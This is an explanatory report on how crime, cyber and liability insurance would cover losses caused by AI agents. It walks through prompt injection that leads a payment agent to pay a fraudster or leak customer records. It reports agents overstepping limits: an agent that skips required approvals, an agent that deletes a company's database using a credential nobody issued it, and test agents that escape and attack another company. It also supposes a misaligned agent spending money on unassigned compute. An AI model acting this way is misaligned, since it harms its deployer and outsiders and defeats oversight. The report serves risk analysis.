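Under the specimen policy's limits and the *Blue Compass* exclusion, the payout depends on two findings. The table applies if the loss is direct, the fraudster's conduct otherwise fits the relevant cover, and the court limits computer and funds transfer fraud cover to unauthorised payments.

| Did the company authorise the payment through its agent? | Did the fraudster mislead a person? | Cover that applies | Insurer pays | Company bears |
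|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Computer and funds transfer fraud | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| No | Yes | Deception | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Yes | Yes | Deception | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Yes | No | None | $0 | $400,000 |

The company recovers nothing if a court finds that the agent's payment was the company's own act but that deceiving the agent did not deceive the company. A court could make both findings, because a tool can act for its owner without being a person who can be deceived. But an insurer would find it awkward to argue for both, because if the company made the payment through its software, it is hard to see why it did not also receive the fraudster's message that way. A court that noticed the inconsistency would probably award at least $100,000.

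The insurer also has little reason to argue that no person was misled. It would save $100,000 but give up the exclusion that protects it from paying $350,000. As Twin City did in *Blue Compass*, the insurer will most likely pay $100,000 promptly, call the loss deception and leave the company to sue for the rest.

Winning the lawsuit would bring the company another $250,000. If suing cost $100,000 that it could not recover, the company would need more than a 40% chance of winning to justify the expense. The company's proof of loss, the formal statement of its claim, could affect those odds. The Fifth Circuit held in *Blue Compass* that a trial court could consider the proof of loss when deciding whether to dismiss the case. A company that writes "our accounts team was tricked by a fake supplier" on that form has described deception fraud, even if no member of the team saw the invoice.

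### If an employee approves the payment

Suppose the agent prepares the payment but an employee has to click "approve". Her screen shows the supplier's name, the amount and the fraudster's account number, and she approves the payment because she thinks the account is the supplier's.

The fraudster has now misled a person, although he did so through the agent. The definition in *Blue Compass* does not require him to communicate with her directly, so the exclusion applies and the company recovers $100,000, as in version A. Because the employee clicked, the insurer can also point to someone who knew about and approved the transfer, and perhaps to a natural person who entered data.

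An approval without real review is harder to classify. If an employee releases 200 payments with one click and sees only the total, she has no belief about any particular supplier's account. The company could argue that she was no more misled than if she had not been involved. But she did believe that the payments in the batch were genuine, and most courts would probably regard that as enough to show she was misled.

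### If the fraudster lies in plain text

Now suppose the invoice contains a visible notice that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number, and no hidden command. The agent updates the record and pays.

This makes little difference under a clause that covers fraudulently causing a transfer, but it could be decisive under one that requires a fraudulent entry of data. The fraudster has sent false content through a channel open to him, which is close to the facts of *Universal American*, and the same lie would work on paper. The computer fraud claim would probably fail unless he also forged the sender's address, as in *Medidata*.

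The deception cover fits a plain lie better than a hidden command, because a lie is a false statement meant to mislead. The company must still show that a "person" was misled. If software does not count as a person, the company recovers nothing, though it would have recovered $100,000 had a clerk read the same lie. A judge would have good reason to avoid that result by holding that the company was misled through its agent. That ruling would help this company, but it would limit a later victim of hidden text, with the same policy, to $100,000.

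The company therefore needs evidence of what the agent read. Law firm Morgan Lewis' August 2026 article *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* recommends keeping logs of a system's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. The company should also keep the original invoice file, because a printout may not show the hidden text. Without this evidence, the payment could look like the agent's own mistake. Insurer Chubb's guide *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* gives the example of a finance tool that pays the wrong beneficiary. It says the likely dispute is whether the loss was "fraud" or "error", and warns that many crime policies do not cover pure error.

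### If the injection leaks data

Prompt injection can also make an agent disclose information. Suppose the agent follows hidden instructions to email the company's customer records to the fraudster, and no money moves. The crime policy is of little use, because the company's losses are the costs of investigating the leak, notifying customers and dealing with claims. These costs belong under a cyber policy.

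Most of what insurers and coverage lawyers said about prompt injection in 2025 and 2026 concerns this kind of loss. Bennett and King (2025), in *Deepfakes and Insurance Policy Hot Takes*, call it a "prime example of a new gray area". King is concerned that an attacker can get a public-facing AI to reveal protected data without any breach or unauthorised access, so a policy that requires either might not pay. King and Fishkin, in *Insurance and the Evolving AI Landscape*, say such attacks should trigger typical cyber cover, but would not result from a typical hacking situation.

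King may concede too much by saying that there is no unauthorised access. The fraudster had no right to see the customer records, and he used the agent's authorised access to open them, just as an attacker using SQL injection exploits a program's authorised access. An insurer would answer that the fraudster accessed nothing and only received an email, so the policy's exact wording matters.

The Barton-upon-Humber policy largely avoids the problem. It defines a data breach as the acquisition, access, theft *or disclosure* of protected information in a manner "unauthorised by you". The council never authorised the disclosure, even if it had allowed the agent to open the information. An endorsement also names "prompt injection exploits" as a possible cause of a security failure. But the policy covers stolen money separately, under the £62,500 limit, which the endorsement does not raise.

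Insurers make a similar division in their public guidance. Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* lists a prompt injection attack that steals customer data under breach response costs. In all its examples of funds transfer fraud and social engineering, someone tricks an employee, sometimes with a cloned voice or a faked video call. Chubb assigns a chatbot's leak of customer information to cyber insurance, and invoice fraud with false supplier details to crime insurance. For the invoice fraud, it expects disputes over whether "computer fraud" applies and over social engineering sublimits. Neither guide gives an example of prompt injection that causes an agent to pay a fraudster.

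## Losses from an AI agent that acts against instructions with no fraudster

In version C of the $400,000 loss, nobody lies to the AI agent. The agent is told to clear the overdue bills, and it pays an advance to a genuine but insolvent supplier without the two approvals that a company rule requires. As with version B, the outcome is a forecast.

### Why fraud cover does not fit

The company has a good argument that it never authorised this payment. Its rule required two people to approve, neither did, and nobody at the company knew about the payment until afterwards. Those facts would have helped Mississippi Silicon, where three employees had approved the transfers. But the argument does not help the company here, because computer fraud and funds transfer fraud cover also require a fraud. The supplier sent a genuine bill, and the money went to the right account. Even the broad reading of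 "fraudulently cause a transfer" in *G&G Oil* requires someone to obtain the money by a trick.

The company might argue that the agent was the fraudster, especially if it gave a manager false information to get round the rule. This argument is unlikely to succeed under the Canton and Travelers forms, which specify who must commit the fraud. The Hiscox and ACE forms are less specific, but the company would still have to prove that software was dishonest. ACE also covers only a "taking" of money, and this agent kept nothing.

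Causation is also a problem. The bill was overdue, so the company may have owed the money anyway. The company would have to show that two human approvers would have noticed the supplier's condition and refused to pay. If the supplier failed a month after the payment, the insurer could also argue that the insolvency was an independent event that broke the chain of causation.

Deception cover does not help either, because nobody impersonated anyone. The specimen policy therefore pays nothing, and the company bears the full $400,000.

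### How policies treat a rogue employee

Employee theft cover in crime policies insures some losses that begin inside the company. Courts can read this cover generously, as Fehling, Ahmad and Revis explain in *Compliance, crimes, and coverage* (2023), an article for policyholders. An employee of the food company Cargill lied about the price at which she could sell grain in Albany, New York, so Cargill shipped too much grain there. She embezzled about $3 million, and the surplus shipments cost another $29 million in freight. The policy defined theft as an "unlawful taking" of property. In 2023 the Eighth Circuit held that her control over pricing and records was enough for a taking, and that the freight costs resulted directly from it.

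In a Texas case from the same year, an employee of a tax firm falsified clients' returns to earn larger commissions. He pleaded guilty to mail fraud and money laundering, not theft, but the appeal court still found an unlawful taking.

Both employees were dishonest and enriched themselves. A clerk who skipped an approval to get the bills paid on time would have broken a rule but stolen nothing, and her employer could not claim for employee theft. So the claim in version C would fail even if a court set aside the definition of an employee as a natural person and treated the company's agent exactly like a clerk.

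The definition matters if an agent takes money for its own purposes. Suppose a misaligned agent spends $60,000 of its deployer's money on computing capacity for a project nobody assigned it. An employee who did that could well have committed theft, and *Cargill* suggests that control over the records would be enough for a taking. But the deployer has no employee theft claim because the agent is not a natural person, and there may be no outside fraudster either.

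Cyber policies treat staff misconduct differently. A standard form for financial institutions, which PropertyCasualty360 describes in *Financial Institutions Information Security Protection Policy* (2016), counts unauthorised disclosure of personal information as a security breach even when the person disclosing it had authorised access. Coalition's specimen form (2022) excludes dishonest, criminal or malicious acts only if a senior executive committed or knew about them, so a junior employee's sabotage doesn't deprive the company of cover.

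This part of the analogy suits software better. A company buys insurance partly against misconduct that its leaders neither committed nor knew about, and that reason applies whether a technician or a program caused the loss. The analogy is weaker on recovering money and identifying disloyalty. An insurer that pays for a theft can try to recover the money from the thief, but an AI agent owns nothing, so the insurer could pursue only the software's supplier or someone else with legal responsibility. Evidence of motive, such as debts or a secret bank account, usually reveals an employee's dishonesty, but there may be nothing to distinguish an agent's disloyalty from a misreading of the task.

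### Three boundaries an agent can cross

Whether an agent acted without authority depends on which of three limits it exceeded. *Technical permissions* are what the company's systems allow the agent to do with its access. *Written instructions* are the rules the deployer gave it, whether or not any system enforces them. *Unstated wishes* are what the deployer would have wanted if asked.

Version C could involve any of these limits, depending on how the company set up its approval rule:

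| Boundary | What happens in version C | Is it "unauthorised access"? | Is it use "not authorized by you"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical permissions | The payment system demands two approvals, and the agent defeats the control | Probably | Yes |
| Written instructions | The rule appears only in the agent's instructions | Probably not | Probably |
| Unstated wishes | There is no rule, but no sensible manager would have paid a failing supplier | No | Only if the wish was obvious and the company can prove it |

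A clause about *access* most naturally refers to technical permissions, like the closed gates in *Van Buren*. A clause about *use* is wider. Coalition's form includes use of a computer system "in a manner that is not authorized by you". A company ordinarily limits what it authorises by giving instructions, so an agent that breaks an express rule has arguably made unauthorised use of the system, even with a valid login.

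An insurer can object that treating every act against instructions as unauthorised lets the policyholder define its own cover. A company could instruct its agent never to make a payment that turns out badly, and every bad payment would then be unauthorised. The answer is to count only rules specific enough that someone can tell, before the outcome is known, whether the agent has broken them. A rule requiring two approvals for a $400,000 payment would count, but an instruction to "act prudently" would not.

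A company's unstated wishes are harder to use than its instructions in deciding whether a payment was authorised. Agency law gives them some weight, because an agent's actual authority depends on what it reasonably believes its principal wants. But after a loss, any company can sincerely say that it never wanted the payment. A court should ask for evidence from before the loss, such as the company's earlier refusals to advance money to struggling suppliers.

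Instructions can also conflict. The insurer in version C would point out that the company told the agent to clear *all* its overdue bills. The company would answer that a sensible employee would read the specific approval rule as limiting the general instruction. The insurer's argument would be stronger if the agent had already skipped the rule on thirty other bills and managers had seen this and done nothing, because the agent would then have had reason to treat the rule as unimportant.

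The boundary of technical permissions can be unclear, as an incident at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies, shows. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers relied on, along with the backups. The agent had been doing a routine task and used a credential that nobody had issued to it, according to an account in the AI Incident Database (2026). The system accepted the credential, so in one sense the agent stayed within its technical permissions. But a clerk who finds a colleague's key does not gain permission to open the safe just because the key fits. The better view is that permission depends on what the company issued to the agent as well as on what the system would accept.

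### Cyber cover for a security failure

Under Coalition's form, a security failure requires both a failure of the security of the company's computer systems and one of several listed results, which include loss of data and unauthorised use. If the approval rule in version C existed only in the agent's instructions, the insurer could argue that no security had failed, because an instruction to a language model is not a security control. A company that had built the rule into its payment system would have the stronger argument.

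Beazley (2021), another insurer, covers losses from unauthorised access or use. Its form defines this to include "the use of computer systems in an authorized manner", almost certainly a misprint for "unauthorized". Read literally, the definition would count every ordinary login as a breach. A court would probably correct the error, but until then a policyholder whose agent had valid credentials could cite the definition to support a claim.

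None of this recovers the $400,000. Coalition's form pays for lost money only when someone sends a fraudulent instruction while impersonating the company or one of its business contacts. Beazley's form excludes the transfer of the company's money except under its crime section, which requires fraud by a third party. Its fraudulent instruction cover also excludes accounting errors and the failure or malfunction of any product. In version C, the company could prove a security failure and still collect only the cost of investigating it.

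Morgan Lewis describes a case in which cyber cover is more useful. A company gives an autonomous system access to its network to find and repair security weaknesses. The system instead exploits a weakness, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. The firm points out that there may be no conventional hacker and no unauthorised access at the start, which could determine whether the policy applies.

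The words "at the beginning" matter because the agent's access may have become unauthorised partway through. Exploiting a weakness might have been part of the job, since human security testers break into their clients' systems with permission. But moving into connected systems would have been unauthorised if the company had not given the agent access to them. If the company had given it access to all of them, the company would have to rely on its written instructions.

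The company may not need to win that argument, because the agent exposed data. Coalition's form, like the Barton-upon-Humber policy, covers a disclosure that the company did not authorise, whatever access it had granted. In a sample form from Chubb, the incident response cover defines a cyber incident to include an insured's own failure to properly handle, store, destroy or protect certain data. A company could meet that definition without showing that any person or AI agent exceeded their authority.

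So the kind of harm can matter more than the limit the agent exceeded. Morgan Lewis similarly suggests that cyber cover may still apply when an autonomous system causes a conventional incident such as a data breach, but may apply differently to a poor decision within the system's authority.

### System failure without an attack

Some cyber policies also cover losses from a computer failure that was not caused by an attack. Southwest Airlines bought such cover weeks before a computer failure disrupted its flights in July 2016. The airline put its losses at more than $77 million and collected $50 million from its first four layers of insurance. Liberty, which insured the next $10 million, refused to pay. It disputed about $35 million of spending on customers, including discount codes, travel vouchers and refunds for hotels and rental cars. Without those items, Southwest's losses would not have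 reached Liberty's layer.

In *Southwest Airlines Company versus Liberty Insurance Underwriters, Incorporated*, the policy covered loss incurred "solely as a result of" a system failure. The trial court ruled for Liberty because Southwest had chosen to compensate its customers. Graves (2024), writing for the Fifth Circuit, reversed under Texas law. He relied on a Texas case in which a policyholder was shot, developed gangrene and lost a foot. The court in that case had treated the gunshot as the sole cause because it had set off the infection. Graves wrote that Southwest's decisions were likewise "links in a causal chain that led back to the system failure".

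The court did not decide that Liberty owed the money. Southwest still had to show that the failure alone caused each cost and that payment would not leave it better off than if its computers had worked. Graves singled out a week of extra advertising, bought after a sale was interrupted for one day, as a possible windfall.

On January 27, 2026, the trial court issued a further ruling, which Crowell & Moring, writing for policyholders, calls a "major win". It helped Southwest most by keeping alive its claim that Liberty had refused payment in bad faith. Its effect on the scope of the cover was modest. The policy defined loss as costs that Southwest would not have incurred "but for" the interruption, and the court adopted a magistrate judge's view that this means "except for". Liberty had proposed no other meaning. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Findings, Conclusions,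 and Recommendation of the United States Magistrate Judge* (2025) expressly offer no opinion on whether the policy covers the disputed expenses.

*Southwest* matters for AI agents because the airline's insurers, including Liberty, had sold it cover that did not require an intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses PocketOS to argue that cyber wording assumes an intruder and that an agent with valid credentials may not trigger cover. That is a fair warning about policies that cover only security failures, but it is too pessimistic about policies that also cover system failures.

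The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, later said the company had its data back, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). No published source shows what insurance PocketOS had. Under Coalition's specimen policy, the outage would have outlasted the eight-hour waiting period, and the company could have claimed lost profit and the cost of restoring data, whether a security failure or a system failure caused the outage.

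Beazley's form defines a system failure as an "unintentional and unplanned interruption" without specifying whose intention counts. An insurer would need a strained reading to call the interruption deliberate because the agent chose to delete something. An employee who deliberately deletes the wrong folder does not intend the outage that follows. The company's staff did not plan an interruption, and the OECD attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting its task.

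The form also separates the company's own systems from those of its suppliers. PocketOS kept its database with an outside provider, so it might have needed Beazley's separate cover for failures at a business it depends on. According to Beazley's guidance, data recovery cover does not pay for the value of data that nobody restores, or for restoring data that belongs to others.

An insurer could also argue that a deployer's loss did not result "solely" from the system failure, because the company's decision to give the agent broad permissions was another cause. *Southwest* does not fully settle this point, because the airline's decisions came after the failure, while the decision about permissions came before it. But almost every computer failure follows some earlier decision about maintenance, staffing or design. If such decisions counted as separate causes, system failure cover would hardly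 ever pay, and the Fifth Circuit rejected Liberty's reading of one exclusion because it would have made much of the cover illusory.

Compensation paid to customers may be harder to recover under other policies than it was for Southwest. Beazley's form excludes the value of coupons, price discounts and similar benefits, which could defeat a claim like Southwest's for $16.6 million in discount codes.

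Version C does not fit system failure cover, because the agent, the payment system and the bank all kept running. The company lost money because the agent acted against its instructions.

### Technology and professional liability cover

Professional liability insurance and its technology version pay for clients' claims over simple mistakes, so the company does not need to show that there was a fraudster, an intruder or an unauthorised act. It may help the company's claim if the agent stayed within its permissions, because these policies are meant to cover authorised work done badly.

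In version C, however, the company lost its own money and no client has a claim. The result changes if the company is an accounting firm whose agent paid the $400,000 from a client's account. The client could bring a familiar kind of negligence claim against the firm for leaving a large payment to software without an effective check. PocketOS's customers could likewise have claimed for bookings they lost during the outage.

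A company's promises to its clients can limit this cover. Coalition's cyber form covers some claims by third parties, but not refunds of fees. It also does not cover contractual penalties or service credits beyond what the company would have owed without the contract. A software company that promises a month's free service after any long outage would probably have to fund that promise itself.

The deployer might also sue the agent's supplier, whose technology policy could then pay. Morgan Lewis advises companies to compare their insurance and indemnities with each side's actual control over credentials, configuration and monitoring. A supplier that sold a general coding tool could reasonably object to paying for a loss that occurred because the customer had left a credential where the agent could access it.

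### When the agent harms outsiders

An agent can also damage a stranger's property or break into a stranger's systems. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured expected or intended, so the deployer's cover may depend on whether the agent's deliberate act counts as the deployer's own.

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and had missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging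 Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the suit is not about insurance.

Foreseeable harm is not the same as intended harm, though an insurer facing a similar claim would quote the word "foreseeable". A driver who speeds past a school can foresee an accident without wanting one, and liability insurance exists largely to pay for that sort of carelessness. California's central allegation is that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards. Proving this would not prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face.

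The agents pursued the attack, so the insurer might attribute their purpose to the deployer. The insurer would then have to treat software as having intentions and impute them to a company whose staff had set up a test. The majority in *Quoine* looked instead at the state of mind of the person who wrote the program. Coalition's form likewise limits its exclusion for criminal and malicious acts to what senior executives did or knew. California's statute on autonomous AI prevents a deployer from escaping liability by blaming the AI, but a deployer can be liable for an act it did not intend.

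Cover would therefore depend mostly on what executives knew and when. Knowing that agents sometimes escape is only knowledge of a risk, but cover could end once executives know that an agent is inside another company's network and let it carry on, because they then know of the act itself. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Learning so late hurts OpenAI in a case about poor monitoring, but it would help a deployer argue that this exclusion does not apply. A deployer that told its agent to get a rival's price list "whatever it takes" would find it much harder to call the intrusion an accident.

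Earlier incidents can also limit cover at renewal. Coalition's form excludes any event if, before a date stated in the policy, a senior executive knew about it or could have foreseen that it would lead to a claim. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A deployer with that history could lose cover for claims arising from those events, and an insurer might argue that a later attack was part of the same series.

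A policy may cover the conduct but not the remedy sought. California wants an injunction, surrendered profits, restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Boone and to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Coalition's definition of damages leaves out all of these. Its separate regulatory cover could pay for the defence and any legally insurable penalties if the proceeding arose from a security failure. It would not cover the cost of improving the company's security or complying with an injunction, which could be far higher. The policy would be more likely to cover a suit by the victim for its repair costs.

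The victim may also be able to claim on its own insurance. Someone else's agent is an outsider acting without the victim's permission, so a clause about use "not authorized by you" should easily apply. A clause that requires access by an unauthorised *person* is open to dispute, although the victim could argue that the deployer, a legal person, gained access through its software.

### What each side would have to prove

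| Cover | Likely response | Evidence the company needs | Evidence the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and funds transfer fraud | Nothing for version C | Proof that someone committed a fraud | The genuine bill and correct bank details |
| Employee theft | Nothing, unless an employee used the agent to steal | The employee's instructions to the agent and some benefit to the employee | Logs showing that no employee directed the payment |
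| Deception | Nothing for version C | A message from an impostor | Proof that the supplier was genuine |
| Cyber: security failure | Investigation, lost data and downtime, but not the $400,000 | Permissions and rules from before the loss, and a log of the agent breaking them | Broad permissions, or breaches that managers had tolerated |
| Cyber: system failure | Downtime and restoration; nothing for version C | Times of the outage, lost income and repair costs | Proof that someone planned the interruption, or that the costs would have arisen anyway |
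| Technology or professional liability | Clients' claims; nothing for the company's own loss | The client's demand and the work that went wrong | An exclusion, such as one for contractual promises |
| Liability to strangers | Ordinary damages, if executives did not know of the act | Records of what executives knew and when they tried to stop the agent | Messages showing that they knew and let it continue |

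Several of these disputes depend on what the company had permitted before the loss, so the company needs dated copies of the agent's instructions and access rights as well as a log of its actions. A company that overwrites old instructions may be unable to show which rule the agent broke.

The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for records made at the time. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the PocketOS agent "confessed" to breaking its safety rules. A language model can produce a fluent account of its reasons when asked, but it writes that account after the event. An insurer could fairly ask for the earlier records, and so could a company whose agent had "confessed" to something that would leave the company without cover.

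## How insurers are rewriting policies for AI agents

The forecasts for versions B and C depend on clauses that insurers wrote before companies used AI agents. An insurer can now state that its policy covers certain AI losses, exclude those losses, or leave AI out of the wording and argue about claims as they arise. Insurers took all three approaches in 2026. They publish advertisements more readily than policy forms, and the two do not always match.

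### Silent cover and the cyber precedent

The specimen crime policy does not mention AI, so the company in version B has to argue about whether "a person" includes software. The insurer AXA XL acknowledges in *Generative AI* that AI risks "may or may not be covered" under existing policies. Chubb tells buyers to check whether AI output counts as an "instruction" under their crime policy, and how far "security failure" extends when AI is a contributing cause.

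A policy that doesn't mention AI agents can help the policyholder, because courts generally resolve ambiguous wording against the insurer. On the better reading of the *Blue Compass* definition, the company in version B could recover $350,000. An endorsement stating that deceiving a company's AI agent counts as deceiving a person would make payment more certain but reduce it to $100,000.

Insurers have faced this problem before with cyber losses. Leung and colleagues trace the idea of "silent cyber" to NotPetya, a destructive malware outbreak in 2017, after which companies sought cover under policies written without cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required all property treaty contracts (reinsurance of whole portfolios of property policies) to explicitly affirm or exclude cyber cover by 2020. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush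 In* describes a similar sequence in corporate insurance generally, in which companies won claims under policies with no cyber exclusion and insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

Explicit wording did not guarantee complete cover. Many cyber policies still do not cover money sent to a fraudster, so a company with both cyber and crime policies can end up arguing about which one applies. AI could create more of these gaps because, as Leung and colleagues point out, it may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or just part of the background. They suggest that American regulators adopt disclosure standards modelled on the Lloyd's bulletins, so that buyers know whether a policy expressly covers AI losses, excludes them or does not mention them.

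### Affirmative wording in cyber policies

In March 2024, Coalition (2024) announced an endorsement that "expands the definition of a security failure" to include an AI security event. The endorsement's text, which appears in the Barton-upon-Humber council's policy, defines the event as a "failure of security of computer systems caused by any artificial intelligence technology", including through prompt injection. The failure must also lead to one of four results: lost or damaged data or software, malicious code sent to others, a denial-of-service attack, or access or use that the council did not authorise.

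The original definition already covered a failure of security with any of those results, whatever caused it. That includes failures caused by AI, so on a literal reading the endorsement adds very little. Its value is in making it harder for the insurers to argue that prompt injection is not a security problem, or that a security failure needs a human intruder. The definition also doesn't specify whose AI must cause the failure, so a failure caused by the council's own agent could count.

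Unauthorised access is therefore only one of the listed results that qualify, and an agent's destruction of data is another. But the council must always show that its security failed, and the insurers would dispute this if a misaligned agent had used a valid login to do something it had been told not to do.

The endorsement also extends funds transfer fraud to include instructions sent through deepfakes or other AI technology, but the sender must still be an impostor. The fraudster in version B meets that requirement, but version C involves no impostor.

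Coalition's advertising is bolder, promising "outcome-based coverage" and "no surprises" on its web page about AI risk. In its March 2026 article, Coalition gives the example of an AI agent that accidentally deletes a database, and promises that its cover will absorb the consequences whether a human or an AI model caused the failure.

The wording largely supports this for a deletion or an outage. The council's policy also covers systems failure, and the £250,000 limit and waiting period for lost income are the same as for a security failure, so the council would rarely need to prove which had occurred.

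The term "outcome-based" is misleading for lost money, because whether the insurer pays depends entirely on what caused the loss. Suppose the council's agent sends £50,000 to the wrong business. The council can claim if an impostor sent the payment instruction, but it has no funds transfer claim if the agent chose the recipient itself.

AXA XL introduced an endorsement to its cyber policy in October 2024 for companies building their own generative AI models. AXA XL's *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect* lists three risks:

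- **Data poisoning**, in which an attacker contaminates the data used to train a model.
- **Usage rights infringement**, in which the company fails to get permission to use material such as copyrighted data.
- **Regulatory violations**, such as breaches of the European Union's AI Act.

As AXA XL describes them, none of these requires an intruder in the company's own systems. The insurer says in its announcement that data poisoning includes contamination of training data, "not just the client's data". But a company that uses another firm's agent to pay bills would get little from this endorsement, which the law firm Reed Smith describes as cover for companies investing in or creating generative AI models.

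Beazley announced its own changes in September 2026. The first was a "clarifying endorsement" for AI-related events within its existing cyber cover (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026). Rosanes reports that the endorsement deals with attackers' use of AI but leaves questions open about the client's own use (*What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, 2026).

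A week later, Beazley added endorsements for regulatory penalties and voluntary shutdowns of AI systems, according to *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (Recamara, 2026). The shutdown cover pays for interrupted business or lost earnings when a company has to switch off an AI system (*Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures*, Business Quarter, 2026). That could help a company whose agent starts breaking rules without an intruder being involved. But the cover would not replace money the agent had already paid out, and its usefulness depends on which reasons for a shutdown the contract covers.

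### Stand-alone AI policies

Some insurers sell separate policies for AI losses. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million. Leung and colleagues describe three of the main products, based on the sellers' public materials.

Armilla, an underwriting agency backed by insurers including Chaucer and Axis Capital, launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. It advertises cover for "AI Model Error Liability" and "AI Agent Failures". The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million of cover, which it links to an audit. It advertises cover for hallucination (false output that the AI presents as fact), intellectual property infringement and data leakage by AI agents.

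Neither description requires unauthorised access, but both products are liability policies, which pay when somebody else makes a claim against the company. In versions B and C the company lost its own money, so it would probably recover nothing under either policy. An accounting firm whose agent paid $400,000 out of a client's account would have a much better claim.

Under Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, the insured business guarantees its customers that an AI system will perform to a stated standard, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. If a supplier guarantees that its agent will send 99.5% of payments to the right account, and the agent manages only 99.1%, the customer can claim. It doesn't matter who authorised the wrong payments, unless the guarantee excludes attacks. However, one wrong payment of $400,000 among 10,000 correct ones would not breach the guarantee.

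### What the AI exclusions remove

Verisk's Insurance Services Office released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Two amend commercial general liability insurance, which covers claims against a business for injury or damage. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, while CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third, CG 35 08, amends separate product liability policies.

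The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses". This definition describes the system rather than how it causes harm, so an agent built on a language model meets it even if the agent injures someone by taking an action, such as opening a valve, and not by writing something.

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase as requiring only some causal connection, which is a looser test than the "resulting directly from" wording in a crime policy. Suppose an agent that schedules maintenance postpones repairing a loading ramp, and a visitor falls. The broken ramp is the nearer cause, but the injury also arises out of the agent's decision. If a manager had only used a chatbot to format the repair schedule, the AI would have made no difference to the accident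 and the exclusion should not apply.

Some insurers use broader exclusions. Dubose and Van Houten, who represent policyholders, quote one in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) for claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. An insurer could try to apply that exclusion even to the formatted schedule.

W. R. Berkley's exclusion, form PC 51380, is wider in other respects. It applies to insurance for directors and officers, for professional errors, and for managers of employee benefit plans. According to Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, it excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the development or use of AI, even if the use is only alleged, as well as claims about a company's statements on AI. Independent Agent also quotes the words "by any person or entity", so a supplier's use of AI could be enough to exclude a claim.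 The definition of AI includes more than generative systems. In the trade magazine *Rough Notes*, Joseph Harrington replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "a computer or computers" to show how little cover such an exclusion might leave. The comparison is fair for a company that uses AI throughout its work, but less so for one that rarely uses it.

These exclusions do not affect crime policies. The Verisk forms concern other people's injuries and damage, none of which occurs in versions A to C. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes Berkley's form, which removes cover for a "Claim made against any Insured". A company's loss of its own money is not a claim against it. A deployer could therefore recover a stolen payment under its crime policy while its directors had no cover for a lawsuit blaming them for the loss.

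Berkley's exclusion hurts policyholders more when no fraudster is involved. An accounting firm whose AI agent wrongly paid out a client's money would normally rely on its professional liability insurance. If that policy included the exclusion, PC 51380, the firm would lose this cover whether or not the agent had followed its instructions.

It is hard to tell how many policyholders have these exclusions. State regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, according to The Information, as cited by PYMNTS. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusion records across 49 states by mid-2026. But Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, warns in the same article that an insurer may file an exclusion without using it.

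An insurer can also cap AI losses without excluding them. In April 2026, Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reported that QBE had introduced a sublimit for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model to use it without paying. A policy with $5 million of cover would pay at most about $250,000 for this, or 5% of the total, although the same report puts the AI sublimits at roughly 10%. QBE said it was "not retreating" from AI risks. The sublimit keeps the distinction between authorised and unauthorised acts because it applies to a break-in, so a large bill run up by the company's own agent would need a different clause.

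### The August 2026 Reuters report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies. Reuters then asked insurers how their cyber policies would treat autonomous agents. Its report, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026), draws on interviews with eight executives and with analysts. It found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their policy wording.

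Most of the changes were clarifications rather than exclusions. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, said the company treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". If an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident, QBE's policy still covers the resulting losses. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of Armilla, said cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials. Armilla has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells cover for such cases, but the cyber wordings support it.

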